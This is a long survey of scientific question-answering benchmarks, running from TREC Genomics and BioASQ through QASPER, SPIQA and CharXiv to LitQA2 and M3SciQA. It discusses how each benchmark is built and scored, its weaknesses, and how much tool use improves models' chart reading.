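The answers are also longer. For each relevant paragraph, the annotator wrote down what it contributed, then combined these notes into one passage. The annotators reported that 49.6% of the answers required combining notes, while the rest only simplified the text. These reports are more direct evidence of integration than QASPER's paragraph counts, because they record what the annotators had to do. The deep questions drew on slightly fewer paragraphs than the surface questions, with an average of 1.63 compared with 1.73. A question about why a method works may be hard even when one paragraph contains the answer, and the answer to a simple question may be scattered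 over several.

Long answers are harder to score. Lee and colleagues used ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, and then read 50 of the lowest-scoring answers from each of two systems. About a third were correct but had scored low, either because the system used different words from the reference answer or because the reference answer was wrong.

*ArgSciChat* (Ruggeri, Mesgar and Gurevych, 2022) added conversation and opinion. It contains 41 written dialogues, 498 messages in all, about 20 NLP papers. In each dialogue, one scientist saw only the paper's title and asked questions, and the other, an author of the paper, could see its abstract and introduction. In about 77% of the sentences, the scientists ask for or give information or change the subject. In the other 23%, they ask for or give opinions, as in "Which do you think is the strongest point of your approach?"

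Such a question has no single correct answer, so a model can disagree with the author's reply and still be right. Follow-up questions are easier to justify as a test because a model has to keep track of the conversation. When Ruggeri and colleagues gave LED the earlier messages as well as the question and the paper, its word-overlap score rose from 14.3 to 16.1. Both scores are very low. ArgSciChat is also too small to rank models reliably, and it supplies less of the paper than QASPER does.

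### Answers limited to one paper

Another QASPER question is about which baselines a "neural relation extractor" was compared to. The reference answer is a list of citations that begins "Berant et al. (2013), Yao and Van Durme (2014)". A model gets full marks for copying the list, and neither the annotator nor the model has to open the cited papers. An agent could look up the papers and then name and explain each system. Most readers would find that answer more useful, but it would share few words with the reference answer and score close to zero.

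Limiting answers to the paper itself is reasonable for a test of reading, because each question came from someone who wanted to know about that paper, and annotators paid by the hour could not study everything it cites. But the limit means that no QASPER question requires cross-document integration, even when it is about how the paper compares with other work.

The benchmark doesn't require tools either. Dasigi and colleagues extracted the text from the papers' source files, so a model never has to parse a PDF. McDonald and colleagues started from the PDFs instead, but with their standard models, switching between two extraction methods changed the score by only half a point. Parsing these papers seems to be a small part of the difficulty, at least for questions about running text.

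Finding the right paper makes a large difference to scores. QASPER's official protocol specifies which paper each question is about. In *EGT-KG*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) withheld this information and had small models search all 281 papers in the development set. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, scored 13.4 from the question alone, 14.3 with an ordinary search, and 33.4 when they specified which paper to search.

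Some of that difference is due to questions such as "What datasets do they use?", which don't identify the paper. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore rewords the ambiguous questions before testing GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on groups of 11 QASPER papers.

Extra papers can lower a model's score even when the prompt includes the right one. When Gupta and colleagues added six unrelated papers to the prompt, GPT-5's score fell from 50.6 to 37.9, and it fell to 33.7 when the six were on similar topics. Qwen3-32B fell from 45.1 to 14.1 with the unrelated papers. Ambiguous questions may explain part of these drops too. The experiment tests whether a model can ignore the other papers, which an agent that collects several papers in one session also has to do. It does not test whether a model can combine them.

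### "Unanswerable" questions and agents that can search

The question "What language are the captions in?" has the reference answer "Unanswerable" because the paper doesn't give the language. If the captions come from a public dataset, an agent with a search engine could download it, see that the captions are in English, and answer "English". The official scoring would give that answer zero, and would give full marks to a model that read only the paper and answered "Unanswerable".

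QASPER's "unanswerable" label is correct as a statement about the paper, but it covers two cases that differ once a system can search elsewhere. Some answers are missing from the paper but available in its code, its data or a later publication, and the system should find them. Others are not available anywhere, and the system should say so. QASPER's annotators had no reason to distinguish the two cases, so nobody knows how many of the 810 "unanswerable" labels belong to each. If all of them belonged to the first, a perfect search agent could lose about ten points for answering correctly.

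Annotators can also overlook an answer that is in the paper. Dasigi and colleagues report that annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a question was answerable. But only about one answer in ten is "unanswerable", so two people assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree about 82% of the time. The human score of 69.4 on unanswerable questions also points to frequent disagreement. QASA has a similar problem. After submitting their paper, Lee and colleagues discovered that some questions had no answer in the paper supplied. They later released the dataset in two parts, with 1,554 answerable and 244 unanswerable questions.

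Many researchers, including McDonald and colleagues and Kuehlkamp and colleagues, drop the unanswerable questions. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), which tests how well models retain the content of documents they have learned, explains that success on these questions measures abstention rather than retention. That is a sound reason to drop them from a study of retention, but dropping them from a benchmark for agents would remove a useful test, because an agent that invents an answer after a failed search is worse than one that reports the failure.

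A second solution is to add "according to this paper" to the question. This makes the label fair again, but leaves the agent nothing to search for. To test search and abstention together, annotators would also have to search, and record where and when they looked. An "unanswerable" label could still become wrong if someone later published the missing fact.

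## 2024: SPIQA, CharXiv and questions about figures

Scientific papers often present their main results in a figure or table and only summarise them in the text. Dasigi and colleagues left questions about figures and tables out of their QASPER tests because their model read only text. By 2024 the leading language models also accepted images, and two new benchmarks tested how well they read the figures in papers. SPIQA gives the model every figure and table from one computer science paper, while CharXiv gives it a single chart with no caption.

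### SPIQA's machine-written questions

Pramanick and colleagues built SPIQA from 25,859 papers from 19 computer science conferences held between 2018 and 2023. Few people can write good questions about such papers, and their time is expensive, which is why QASA is so small. Pramanick and colleagues instead had a language model write the questions. They chose Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro after trying several models on 30 papers.

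Gemini received one figure or table at a time, with the passages of the paper that mention it, and wrote a question, an answer and a short rationale. The papers contain 152,487 figures and 117,707 tables, and Gemini wrote one question for each, 270,194 in total.

Pramanick and colleagues set aside 200 papers for testing and checked the questions about them by hand. They removed questions that were trivial, had wrong or unclear answers, repeated another question about the same paper, or depended only on the passages. The final test set has 666 questions about 118 papers. They report discarding only about 11% of the questions, but the 118 papers have 1,115 figures and tables, so at one question per figure or table they must have discarded more than that. They did not filter the 262,524 training questions, which probably have similar faults.

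The questions read naturally. Annotators asked to tell human questions from machine ones in a mixed set answered "unsure" 85% of the time. But the questions may not be ones a reader would want to ask, and a test written entirely by one model may favor that model. Pramanick and colleagues therefore added two test sets with human-written questions from QASA and QASPER. They searched the marked evidence for phrases such as "As shown in Table 3", then checked that the figure or table helped to answer the question.

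| Test set | Questions | Papers | Figures and tables per paper | Who wrote the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 666 | 118 | 9.4 | Gemini, from one figure or table and related passages |
| QASA | 228 | 65 | 12.2 | People who had read or skimmed the paper |
| QASPER | 493 | 314 | 7.1 | People who had read only the title and abstract |

### L3Score

SPIQA's answers are free text, about 15 words long on average, so they are hard to score by word overlap. Pramanick and colleagues proposed L3Score, which uses GPT-4o as a judge. The judge must reply "yes" or "no" to whether the model's answer means the same as the reference answer.

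A language model chooses each word by first assigning a probability to every option. An ordinary judge's verdict discards these probabilities, so a "yes" with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. L3Score keeps them. If *l*<sub>yes</sub> and *l*<sub>no</sub> are the logarithms of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then

L3Score = exp(*l*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*l*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*l*<sub>no</sub>)).

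The exponential of a log-probability is the probability itself, so the L3Score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72, "no" 0.18 and all other words 0.10, the L3Score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80.

OpenAI's software returns only the five most probable words, which may not include "yes" or "no". If both are missing, the score is zero. If one is missing, the researchers estimate its probability as the smaller of two values: the lowest of the five probabilities, and the total probability left for all other words. For example, if the five are 0.90 for "yes" and 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 for words other than "no", the lowest is 0.01 and the remainder is 0.02. The estimate for "no" is then 0.01, and the score is 0.90 / 0.91, or about 0.99.

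Word overlap was inadequate for judging these answers. On the generated test set, LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, scored 34.7 on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 35.5. LLaVA's answers used roughly the right words but usually had the wrong meaning, so its average L3Score, multiplied by 100, was 13.9, compared with 53.5 for Gemini.

However, L3Score depends heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-4o's answers to the QASA questions scored 46.2 with GPT-4o as the judge, 68.6 with an early Gemini model, and 39.6 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The three judges ranked the strongest models in much the same order, so the score is useful for comparing models under one judge. But it is not a percentage of correct answers, and researchers cannot compare scores from different judges.

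### Three tasks

SPIQA has three tasks. In the simplest, the model answers directly from all of a paper's figures and tables, with their captions. In the second, it also gets the paper's full text. In the third, it gets only the figures, tables and captions, and must say which figure or table is relevant before it answers. The table gives L3Scores for the generated test set.

| Model | Figures and tables only | Full paper | Find the figure, then answer | Correct figure found |
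|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 85.6% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 56.7 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.5 | 61.8 | 64.7 | 85.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.2 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 86.2% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 11 points higher when instructed to find the relevant figure first, although it received no extra information. Much of its difficulty with the simplest task therefore came from handling about nine images at once rather than from reading the right one. GPT-4o gained only two points from the same instruction.

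The human-written questions were much harder. With figures and tables only, GPT-4o scored 46.2 on the QASA questions and 46.7 on the QASPER questions, compared with 64.0 on the generated ones. Adding the full paper raised each score by only 1.4 points, so missing text is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. A likelier one is that Gemini wrote clear questions with short, definite answers, while people's questions and answers varied more.

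Pramanick and colleagues also had an experienced machine-learning researcher answer a fifth of the generated questions. The researcher found the correct figure 94.9% of the time but had an L3Score of 68.1, barely above GPT-4o's 66.4 on the same questions. Pramanick and colleagues attribute the small gap to having a single reference answer for each question. One person also could not be an expert on every paper, so 68.1 is not an upper limit on human performance. The result still suggests that a model could read figures much better than GPT-4o without scoring much higher.

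SPIQA's training questions may be its most useful part. After training on them, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 13.9 to 45.5 on the test set generated by Gemini and from 9.6 to 33.5 on the QASA questions. The QASA gain matters more because people wrote those questions, so the model could not have improved on them just by learning Gemini's style.

### Why one figure is usually enough

Pramanick and colleagues present SPIQA as a test of integrating information across several figures and tables. The model being tested receives them all, but a typical question probably requires only one figure or table, because Gemini received only one when it wrote the question.

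Suppose the 2025 wheat paper has one chart of rainfall by year and another of yield by year. The question "Which variety yielded more in the driest year?" requires both charts. A model given only the yield chart lacks the information to write and answer that question. It will instead generate a question like "Which variety yielded more in 2023?", which doesn't require the rainfall chart. The exception is when a passage that mentions the yield chart also discusses rainfall, but even then the model gets only a summary of the rainfall chart.

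When the model must first find the relevant figure, the scoring measures whether its top choice is correct. This makes sense only if one figure or table is enough to answer the question. The paper's other figures serve mainly as distractors. Choosing the relevant figure is a useful skill, but it is different from combining figures. A simple control would be to show the model only the figure from which Gemini wrote the question. If the score stayed the same or rose, the other figures would be unnecessary.

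The way Gemini wrote the questions also seems to have made the right figure easier to find. GPT-4o found it for 85.6% of the generated questions, 70.4% of the QASPER questions and 63.6% of the QASA questions. The QASPER papers have fewer figures and tables than the papers in the generated set, so the number of distractors cannot explain all of this difference. A model that writes a question while looking at a chart probably reuses words from its labels and caption, which make the chart easier to identify, while people who have seen only the abstract cannot do this.

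A person who has read the whole paper could write a question that spans two tables, so some of the QASA questions may need both. But all the evidence in SPIQA comes from the paper supplied, so no question needs a second one. None of the tasks requires a tool call either, because Pramanick and colleagues extracted the figures in advance and the model selects one by naming it in its reply. SPIQA is thus a fixed-context benchmark that tests multimodal reading and some figure selection.

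### The stress test behind CharXiv

On SPIQA's generated questions, GPT-4o scored 71.4 on schematic diagrams, 65.2 on tables and 56.7 on plots and charts. Diagrams usually have labels that the model can read, but the answer to a question about a plot may depend on the height of a line or the position of a point.

On some older chart benchmarks, small open models, which anyone can download, had scored higher than the best commercial models. In *CharXiv*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) suspected that these open models had learned the benchmarks rather than how to read charts. Programs had generated the charts and questions in two of the benchmarks, FigureQA and DVQA, from a few templates, and ChartQA took its charts from only four websites. Developers had also trained many open models on questions from the same collections.

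To check, the researchers took 174 questions from these three benchmarks and made two variants. The first kept the charts but used new questions that did not follow the templates. The second kept the question types but replaced the charts with ones of similar complexity from arXiv.

The accuracy of SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% on the original questions to 28.7% on new questions about the same charts. With 174 questions, each score has a standard error of up to four points, far too little to explain a 34.5-point drop. Most of the other open models also got worse on both variants, while the commercial models scored about the same. Harder questions should have lowered the commercial models' scores too, so the open models' original scores must have depended partly on familiar wording and charts.

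This stress test is a kind of control condition. It checks whether a model's ability to read charts carries over to new questions, whereas removing the image checks whether the model needs the charts at all. SPHINX V2 may well have needed the charts to score 63.2%, but it lacked the transferable chart-reading ability that people had taken the score to measure.

### How CharXiv chose its charts

Wang and colleagues wanted charts that varied as much as those in real papers. They downloaded all arXiv papers in eight subjects from January 2020 to September 2023 and extracted the figures. Most of these were not charts, so they used software that converts each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. They kept figures whose lists were fairly similar to the average list for charts in existing benchmarks, using a threshold loose enough to include unusual charts.

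They then drew 750 of these figures at random for each subject and year. Graduate students viewed the figures ten at a time and chose one chart from each ten that looked different from those they had already chosen. Eight subjects and four years make 32 groups, so this step could yield at most 2,400 charts. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and charts that were blurry or poorly labelled, which left 2,323.

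Many of the charts have several panels, or combine lines and bars in one plot. Wang and colleagues resized every image to 1,024 pixels on its longer side, so each panel in a row of four is only about 250 pixels wide.

### Questions that need only the chart

Each chart has five questions. Four are descriptive and ask about basic elements, such as the title, an axis label, the number of labelled ticks or whether any lines cross. The researchers wrote 19 templates for these questions and chose which to use for each chart. One of the four is always unanswerable, for instance because it asks for the title of a chart that has none.

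These questions stay unanswerable even for an agent that can search, unlike some of QASPER's unanswerable questions. If a chart has no printed title, "not applicable" is the correct answer whatever tools the agent has.

The fifth question requires reasoning and is different for every chart. Graduate students wrote these questions, and for each chart they could use, change or ignore ten suggestions from GPT-4V. The questions ask for comparisons, estimates or calculations, and each has a short, definite answer. GPT-4o judges whether the model's answer is correct.

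Wang and colleagues wrote the reasoning questions so that a model could answer them without the caption, the surrounding text or expert knowledge. They criticised an earlier benchmark, MMC, because some of its questions required knowing which algorithm an abbreviation in the legend stood for, so a model could read the chart perfectly and still answer incorrectly.

Suppose the wheat paper's chart has a solid line and a dashed line, and only the caption explains that the dashed line is the older variety. CharXiv could include a question about the rainfall at which the two lines cross, but not one about the rainfall at which the new variety overtakes the old one, which is what a plant breeder would want to know. This restriction is sensible for a test of chart reading, because a wrong answer then probably means that the model misread the chart or reasoned badly about it. But it also rules out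 any question that requires connecting a chart with the rest of its paper. SPIQA includes captions, though removing them lowered GPT-4o's L3Score on the generated questions by only about two points.

### Scores in 2024

Wang and colleagues released the answers for 1,000 of the charts and kept the answers for the other 1,323 private. The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 public reasoning questions, by type of answer. The shares in the second column are inferred from the reported scores. The third column shows GPT-4o's accuracy when it guessed from the question without seeing the chart.

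| Answer | Share of questions | GPT-4o without the chart | GPT-4o with the chart | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text printed in the chart | 44% | 4.3% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Another short phrase | 10% | 39.4% | 61.6% | 77.8% |
| Number printed in the chart | 23% | 5.6% | 47.8% | 84.9% |
| Another number | 23% | 16.2% | 34.5% | 83.4% |
| All | 100% | 10.8% | 47.1% | 80.5% |

The control condition shows that GPT-4o needed the chart to answer most of the questions. The exception is a small group whose answers are phrases that need not appear in the chart. GPT-4o scored 39.4% on these by guessing, probably because the question often leaves only a few plausible answers.

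GPT-4o scored highest of the 24 models that Wang and colleagues tested, well ahead of the best open model, InternVL Chat V1.5, which scored 29.2%. GPT-4o trailed people most, by almost 49 points, on questions whose answers are numbers that may not appear in the chart. These questions can require estimating a value from its position, counting objects or doing arithmetic, all easier with software.

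The descriptive questions were easier, and GPT-4o got 84.5% of them right, compared with 92.1% for people. But most models failed at the apparently simple task of counting the labelled ticks on both axes. People were right 92.9% of the time and GPT-4o 59.8%, while 20 of the 24 models scored below 10%. On charts with six or more panels, accuracy on descriptive questions fell by 10% to 30% for the commercial models and by 30% to 50% for the open ones. The reasoning scores showed no clear relation to the number of panels.

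Some models were oddly inconsistent on the unanswerable questions, which a single average for those questions would have hidden. IDEFICS 2 Chatty, an open model, answered almost 90% of the questions about missing titles and axis labels as if they existed, but correctly rejected more than 90% of the questions about missing legends and line crossings.

The human score of 80.5% is not a firm upper limit. The questions need no special expertise, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the missing points reflect mistakes by the participants or errors in the automatic grading.

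### Scores in 2026, with and without tools

By May 2026 the best models had passed the human score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives scores on the 1,000 public reasoning questions with and without Python tools. The settings were otherwise the same, with the model on its highest reasoning setting, and each score is an average of five runs.

Two wikis that summarise Anthropic's system cards provide further scores. *Claude Opus 4.6* gives scores without tools for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* gives scores with and without tools for the models Anthropic released in June. The score for Mythos Preview with tools comes from the Opus 4.8 system card.

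| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.3% | 90.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 9.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 92.5% | 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% | 4.6 |

Tools help on CharXiv, where they cut Opus 4.8's share of wrong answers from 19.5% to 10.1%. But the benchmark does not require them, since Opus 4.8 matched the human score of 80.5% without tools. Fable 5 without tools did nearly as well as Opus 4.8 with them. A CharXiv score of about 89% could therefore come from either good tool use or a better model working without tools.

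A score with tools also does not show whether a model has the other abilities that a research agent needs. The model works as an agent in that it runs code in a loop, but everything it needs is in one image, so it does not have to search for a paper, decide which figure to trust or combine two sources. Some 2026 benchmarks include questions about figures from several papers, which is a different task.

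In May, Anthropic described CharXiv as nearly saturated after allowing for questions that have wrong reference answers or can't be answered. Even a model that answered every valid question correctly would lose points on those. The answers to the public questions have also been available since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. That would raise scores without tools and leave less room for tools to help, so the shrinking gains in the table may not be due entirely to improvements in how well models read figures.

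### What tools do with a chart

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives more detail about the tools used in a later chart benchmark. The model gets the image as a file, a sandbox for running code, and a tool for cropping images. With these, it can do at least two things that are difficult when it only looks at the chart.

A model that looks at a whole figure can miss a small tick label or confuse two thin lines in one panel. With the cropping tool, it can look at that panel again, enlarged and on its own, which helps it focus on the relevant details. Cropping cannot add detail that the original image lacks.

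Code also lets the model measure. Suppose it has to read the yield at one point on the wheat paper's chart. It can use code to find the height of the point and of two labelled ticks, in pixels from the top of the image. If the ticks for values *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are at heights *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, and the point is at height *y*, then on an ordinary linear axis its value is

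*v* = *v*<sub>1</sub> + (*v*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>) × (*y* − *y*<sub>1</sub>) / (*y*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>).

If the tick for 3 tonnes is at pixel 400, the tick for 5 tonnes is at pixel 200 and the point is at pixel 262, the yield is 3 + 2 × (−138) / (−200) = 4.38 tonnes per hectare. A one-pixel error changes the result by only 0.01 tonnes. A model estimating the value without measuring pixels might have output 4.2 or 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, the same method works with the logarithms of the tick values.

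Tools supplement chart reading but don't replace it, because the model still has to identify what to measure. If it picks the wrong line or misreads a tick label, the code will return a precise but wrong answer.

### How much tools help depends on the questions

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 on five benchmarks of charts or scientific figures, with and without tools. The gains vary widely.

| Benchmark | Material | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
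|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro | Varied charts, including infographics and dashboards | 69.4% | 72.3% | 2.9 |
| FigQA | Figures from biology papers | 80.4% | 87.3% | 6.9 |
| CharXiv | Charts from arXiv papers | 80.5% | 89.9% | 9.4 |
| ChartMuseum | Charts whose unlabelled elements the model must compare or trace | 75.8% | 89.7% | 13.9 |
| Chartography | Specialised charts, such as contour maps and wind roses | 17.0% | 75.0% | 58.0 |

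Tools may help most when an answer depends on position or size rather than on printed text, which would explain the pattern. ChartQAPro includes hypothetical and conversational questions, which code does little to answer. Chartography, from the company Surge AI, accepts a numerical answer only if it falls within a range that experts set for that chart, so a rough estimate often fails. Results from one model on five benchmarks are not enough to prove this explanation, but they show that the gain from tools has no typical size.

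Part of any gain from tools could come from extra computation, since a model that calls tools also spends longer on the question. However, Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored much higher on Chartography with tools at the same or lower cost, so letting the model crop and measure figures was a better use of money than letting it think for longer.

Tools can also hide differences between models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model scored 42.6% on Chartography without tools, 13 points more than Opus 5. With tools, it scored 86.2% and Opus 5 scored 83.0%, a lead of only 3.2 points. A researcher who wants to know which model sees charts better needs the scores without tools. The scores with tools may matter more when choosing a model for work that allows code.

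Chartography nearly required tools for Opus 4.8, which could answer only about one question in six without them. Later models depend on tools less. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 web page from Anthropic, lists scores without tools ranging from 44.8% to 73.4%. The highest nearly matches Opus 4.8's score with tools six months earlier.

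## 2006 to 2025: earlier datasets that required search or several papers

In 2006, biologists were already judging how well systems searched full-text papers, and several later datasets involve more than one paper. Papers on newer benchmarks often describe the whole field as giving the model everything it needs to answer. *PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, says that scientific question-answering benchmarks test answers from "a single paper or a pre-retrieved corpus". That is true of PubMedQA, QASPER, SPIQA and CharXiv.

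These datasets test systems on three tasks that are easy to confuse. In *finding*, a system gets a question such as "At how many sites did the 2025 trial of a new wheat variety in the Kenyan highlands take place?" and has to locate one paper among thousands. In *combining*, it gets that paper and a 2019 paper on the old variety, and has to calculate how much more the new variety yields. In *finding and combining*, it gets only the question about yields and has to locate both papers before calculating the difference.

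A system that is good at finding papers and good at combining their information can still do badly when it has to do both. One missing paper can make the answer wrong, and the risk of missing one grows with the number of papers needed.

### TREC Genomics and BioASQ

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of search-engine evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency. In its Genomics track, systems searched 162,259 full-text articles from 49 journals for answers to 28 questions in 2006 and 36 in 2007. One 2006 question was "What is the role of PrnP in mad cow disease?" The 2007 questions came from working biologists and asked for lists, such as the blood proteins whose levels change when lupus is highly active.

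The systems returned ranked passages rather than written answers. Expert judges marked which passages were relevant and which aspect of the answer each one covered. For the lupus question, each protein was an aspect. One of the scores gave credit for covering new aspects but not for repeating old ones, so a system usually had to draw on several papers to score well on it. TREC Genomics therefore tested whether systems could find relevant passages, but the reader still had to combine them into an answer.

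In BioASQ, an annual competition that began in 2013, systems answer questions written by biomedical experts. Each question calls for a yes or no, a single fact, a list or a short summary. In phase A, a system gets the question and returns relevant papers and passages from PubMed. In phase B, it gets the papers and passages that the experts chose and writes the answer.

For questions about a single fact, BioASQ lets a system submit several ranked answers and scores them by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If the first correct answer is at position *r*, the system gets 1/*r*, so a first correct answer in second place earns 0.5. MRR is the average over all questions. *Biomedical Question Answering* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best scores on fact and list questions rose from about 20% in the first competition to about 50% in the eighth, as participants adopted language models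 such as BioBERT.

The BioASQ dataset grew from 310 questions to 4,721 in ten years. Its experts list about nine papers per question on average, but some questions need fewer. One abstract that describes papilin as a secreted protein is enough to answer "Is the protein Papilin secreted?", and further abstracts only confirm it. List questions are more likely to need several papers, since different papers may supply different items. BioASQ has used only titles and abstracts since 2016, so it doesn't test whether a system can find a fact in the body of a paper.

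*Recent Advances in Automated Question Answering In Biomedical Domain* (Das Baksi, 2021) defines open-domain question answering as producing an answer when given only the question. BioASQ originally split this task into search (phase A) and answering (phase B), which makes it easier to see whether a failure came from the search or from the answer. But systems in phase B receive papers chosen by experts, so their scores don't reflect the effect of their own bad searches. In 2024 the organisers added phase A+, in which systems answer before they receive those papers. For some list questions, this requires finding several papers and combining information from them.

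### MedHop and emrQA

MedHop, which Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel released in 2018, has 2,508 questions about which drugs interact. Each comes with about nine candidate drugs and an average of 36 abstracts. A program generated the questions by taking a known interaction from DrugBank, a drug database, and looking for a chain of abstracts that connects the two drugs. For example, one abstract might report that the first drug acts on protein A, another that protein A affects protein B, and a third that the second drug acts on protein B. No single abstract is supposed to mention both drugs.

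MedHop therefore tests whether a system can combine information from several abstracts, without requiring it to search beyond those supplied. A human annotator who read the abstracts in each chain thought that the answer followed, or was at least likely, in only 68% of the cases checked. In most of the others, the abstracts did not report the link between the proteins.

The original version also had a shortcut. Some drugs interact with many others, so a program that always picked the candidate most often correct in the training data scored 58%, while the best trained reading model scored 48%. Welbl and colleagues also made a version with random codes in place of the drug names. On that version the shortcut scored 10% and the reading model 34%, so it is a much better test of whether a model uses the abstracts.

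emrQA, also from 2018, often appears in lists of biomedical benchmarks, but it is about patients' medical records. Its makers took question templates written by experts, such as "Has the patient ever been on {medication}?", and filled them in from existing annotations of clinical notes. Jin and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that the answers were usually incomplete and that a reader often needed no medical knowledge to answer. Some questions may require several notes about the same patient, but none requires a scientific paper, so emrQA does not test any of the three tasks.

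### LitQA2 and the PaperQA2 agent

The first LitQA, from 2023, had 50 questions. Its successor, LitQA2, has 248, of which 199 are public. Biologists wrote these multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. The system gets only the question and the answer options, one of which is that there is not enough information to answer.

This dataset tests whether a system can find the right paper. Each question has one known source paper, so researchers can check whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from misreading that paper.

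FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, built an agent called PaperQA2 for this kind of question. One of its tools searches for papers by keyword. Another ranks passages from those papers, has a language model summarise each one in light of the question, and scores the summaries for relevance. A third follows citations to and from the papers already found, and a fourth writes an answer from the best summaries. The agent chooses the order of these calls and can search again if it has too little evidence.

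*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and Laurent, 2024) compared PaperQA2 with experts who had unlimited time and full internet access. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the LitQA2 questions correctly and the experts 67.7%. Of the questions they chose to answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the experts 73.8%. These figures imply that PaperQA2 attempted about 77% of the questions and got 11% of the full set wrong, while the experts attempted about 92% and got 24% wrong. The agent's advantage was in declining questions it might get wrong rather than in knowing more.

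"Synthesis" in the title refers to tasks other than LitQA2. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 look for contradictions between papers and write Wikipedia-style articles from the literature. The articles were significantly more accurate than the existing Wikipedia ones. Both tasks involve finding and combining information, but neither has a fixed set of questions with reference answers, so other researchers can't rerun them as easily as LitQA2.

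Search engines and their contents change, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. *Aviary* (2024) therefore includes a local version of PaperQA2 that omits the citation tool and searches a fixed collection, with more than 100 papers for every question. However, finding one paper among a few thousand is easier than finding it in the whole literature. AstaBench, a 2025 collection of benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI, reuses some of the LitQA2 questions and gives all agents the same search tools.

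### LAB-Bench

LitQA2 is one of eight parts of LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about practical biology. Experts wrote many of the questions, and programs generated others, especially those about DNA sequences and databases. The other parts cover figures, tables, supplementary files, laboratory protocols and gene cloning.

Most LAB-Bench questions do not involve several papers. Questions about figures and tables include the image, and questions about protocols include the text. Questions about supplementary files resemble those in LitQA2, since the system has to find one paper and then open an accompanying file. The database questions are not about papers, but in practice they require outside software because few models could reproduce the entries without it.

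In the original tests, biologists could use the internet, while the models had no tools. The biologists did better on nearly every part. On the parts that require looking something up, the models had to answer from memory or decline, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would have searched. The comparison was fairer on FigQA, the part about figures, because everyone saw the same image. People scored about 77% on FigQA, and Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded that in 2026 even without tools.

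### ScholarQABench

ScholarQABench was the first of these benchmarks to make finding and combining papers its main task. It appeared in November 2024 with OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers and writes answers with citations. Experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience wrote 2,967 questions that a literature review would answer, such as how several methods for the same problem compare. The system being tested has to find the papers itself, and a good answer usually cites several.

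Such answers run to several paragraphs, so there is no single correct wording to compare them with. For 100 computer science questions, experts listed the points that a good answer should contain, and a language model checks each answer for those points. For another 108 questions, experts wrote full answers. The other 2,759 questions, 93% of the total, have no reference answer, and the automatic scoring mainly checks whether the cited passages support the claims. An answer that reports each paper accurately can do well on that check without connecting the papers.

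OpenScholar, running on a small model with 8 billion parameters, scored a few points higher than GPT-4o on the computer science questions. When GPT-4o had no search tool, 78–90% of the papers it cited did not exist. In blind comparisons with expert-written answers to the 108 questions, other experts preferred the small system's answer 51% of the time, the answer from a version built on GPT-4o 70% of the time, and the answer from GPT-4o alone 32% of the time. Search improved the answers, though experts may prefer an answer for its length or breadth as well as for how well it combines the evidence.

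### M3SciQA

In *M3SciQA*, Li, Shangguan and colleagues (2024) asked models questions that required using a figure in one paper to find the answer in the text of another. A question of this kind about the wheat papers would be "How did the paper that introduced the variety with the lowest yield in this chart measure drought tolerance?" The model would have to read the chart, work out which cited paper introduced that variety, and find the answer there.

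The benchmark has 1,452 questions about 70 groups of papers. Each group contains one main paper on natural language processing and the papers it cites, about 43 on average. Three graduate students chose figures and tables and wrote 300 questions that each point to one cited paper. GPT-4 then wrote questions about the text of the cited papers and combined them with the students' questions. The students checked the results.

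Li and colleagues tested the two halves of the task separately. In the first test, a model saw the figure and ranked the cited papers by relevance. GPT-4o did best, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.50, compared with 0.80 for experts and 0.13 for random ranking. In the second, a text-only model received GPT-4o's top three papers and answered the question about the text. GPT-4 judged each answer as wrong, half right or right. The best model, Command R+, scored 33.3%. Experts scored 76.5%, but they were given the correct paper.

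GPT-4o ranked the correct paper in the top three no more than 53% of the time, according to Li and colleagues' breakdown of its rankings. Many of the wrong answers in the second test were therefore probably due to the correct paper not being among the three provided, and the 33.3% is a poor measure of how well Command R+ reads. Li and colleagues chose three papers because they took GPT-4o's MRR to mean that the correct paper was typically in about second place. But MRR is an average of reciprocals, which is a poor guide to the average position. A model that ranked the correct paper first half the time and fortieth the other half would have an MRR of 0.51 and an average position of 20.5.

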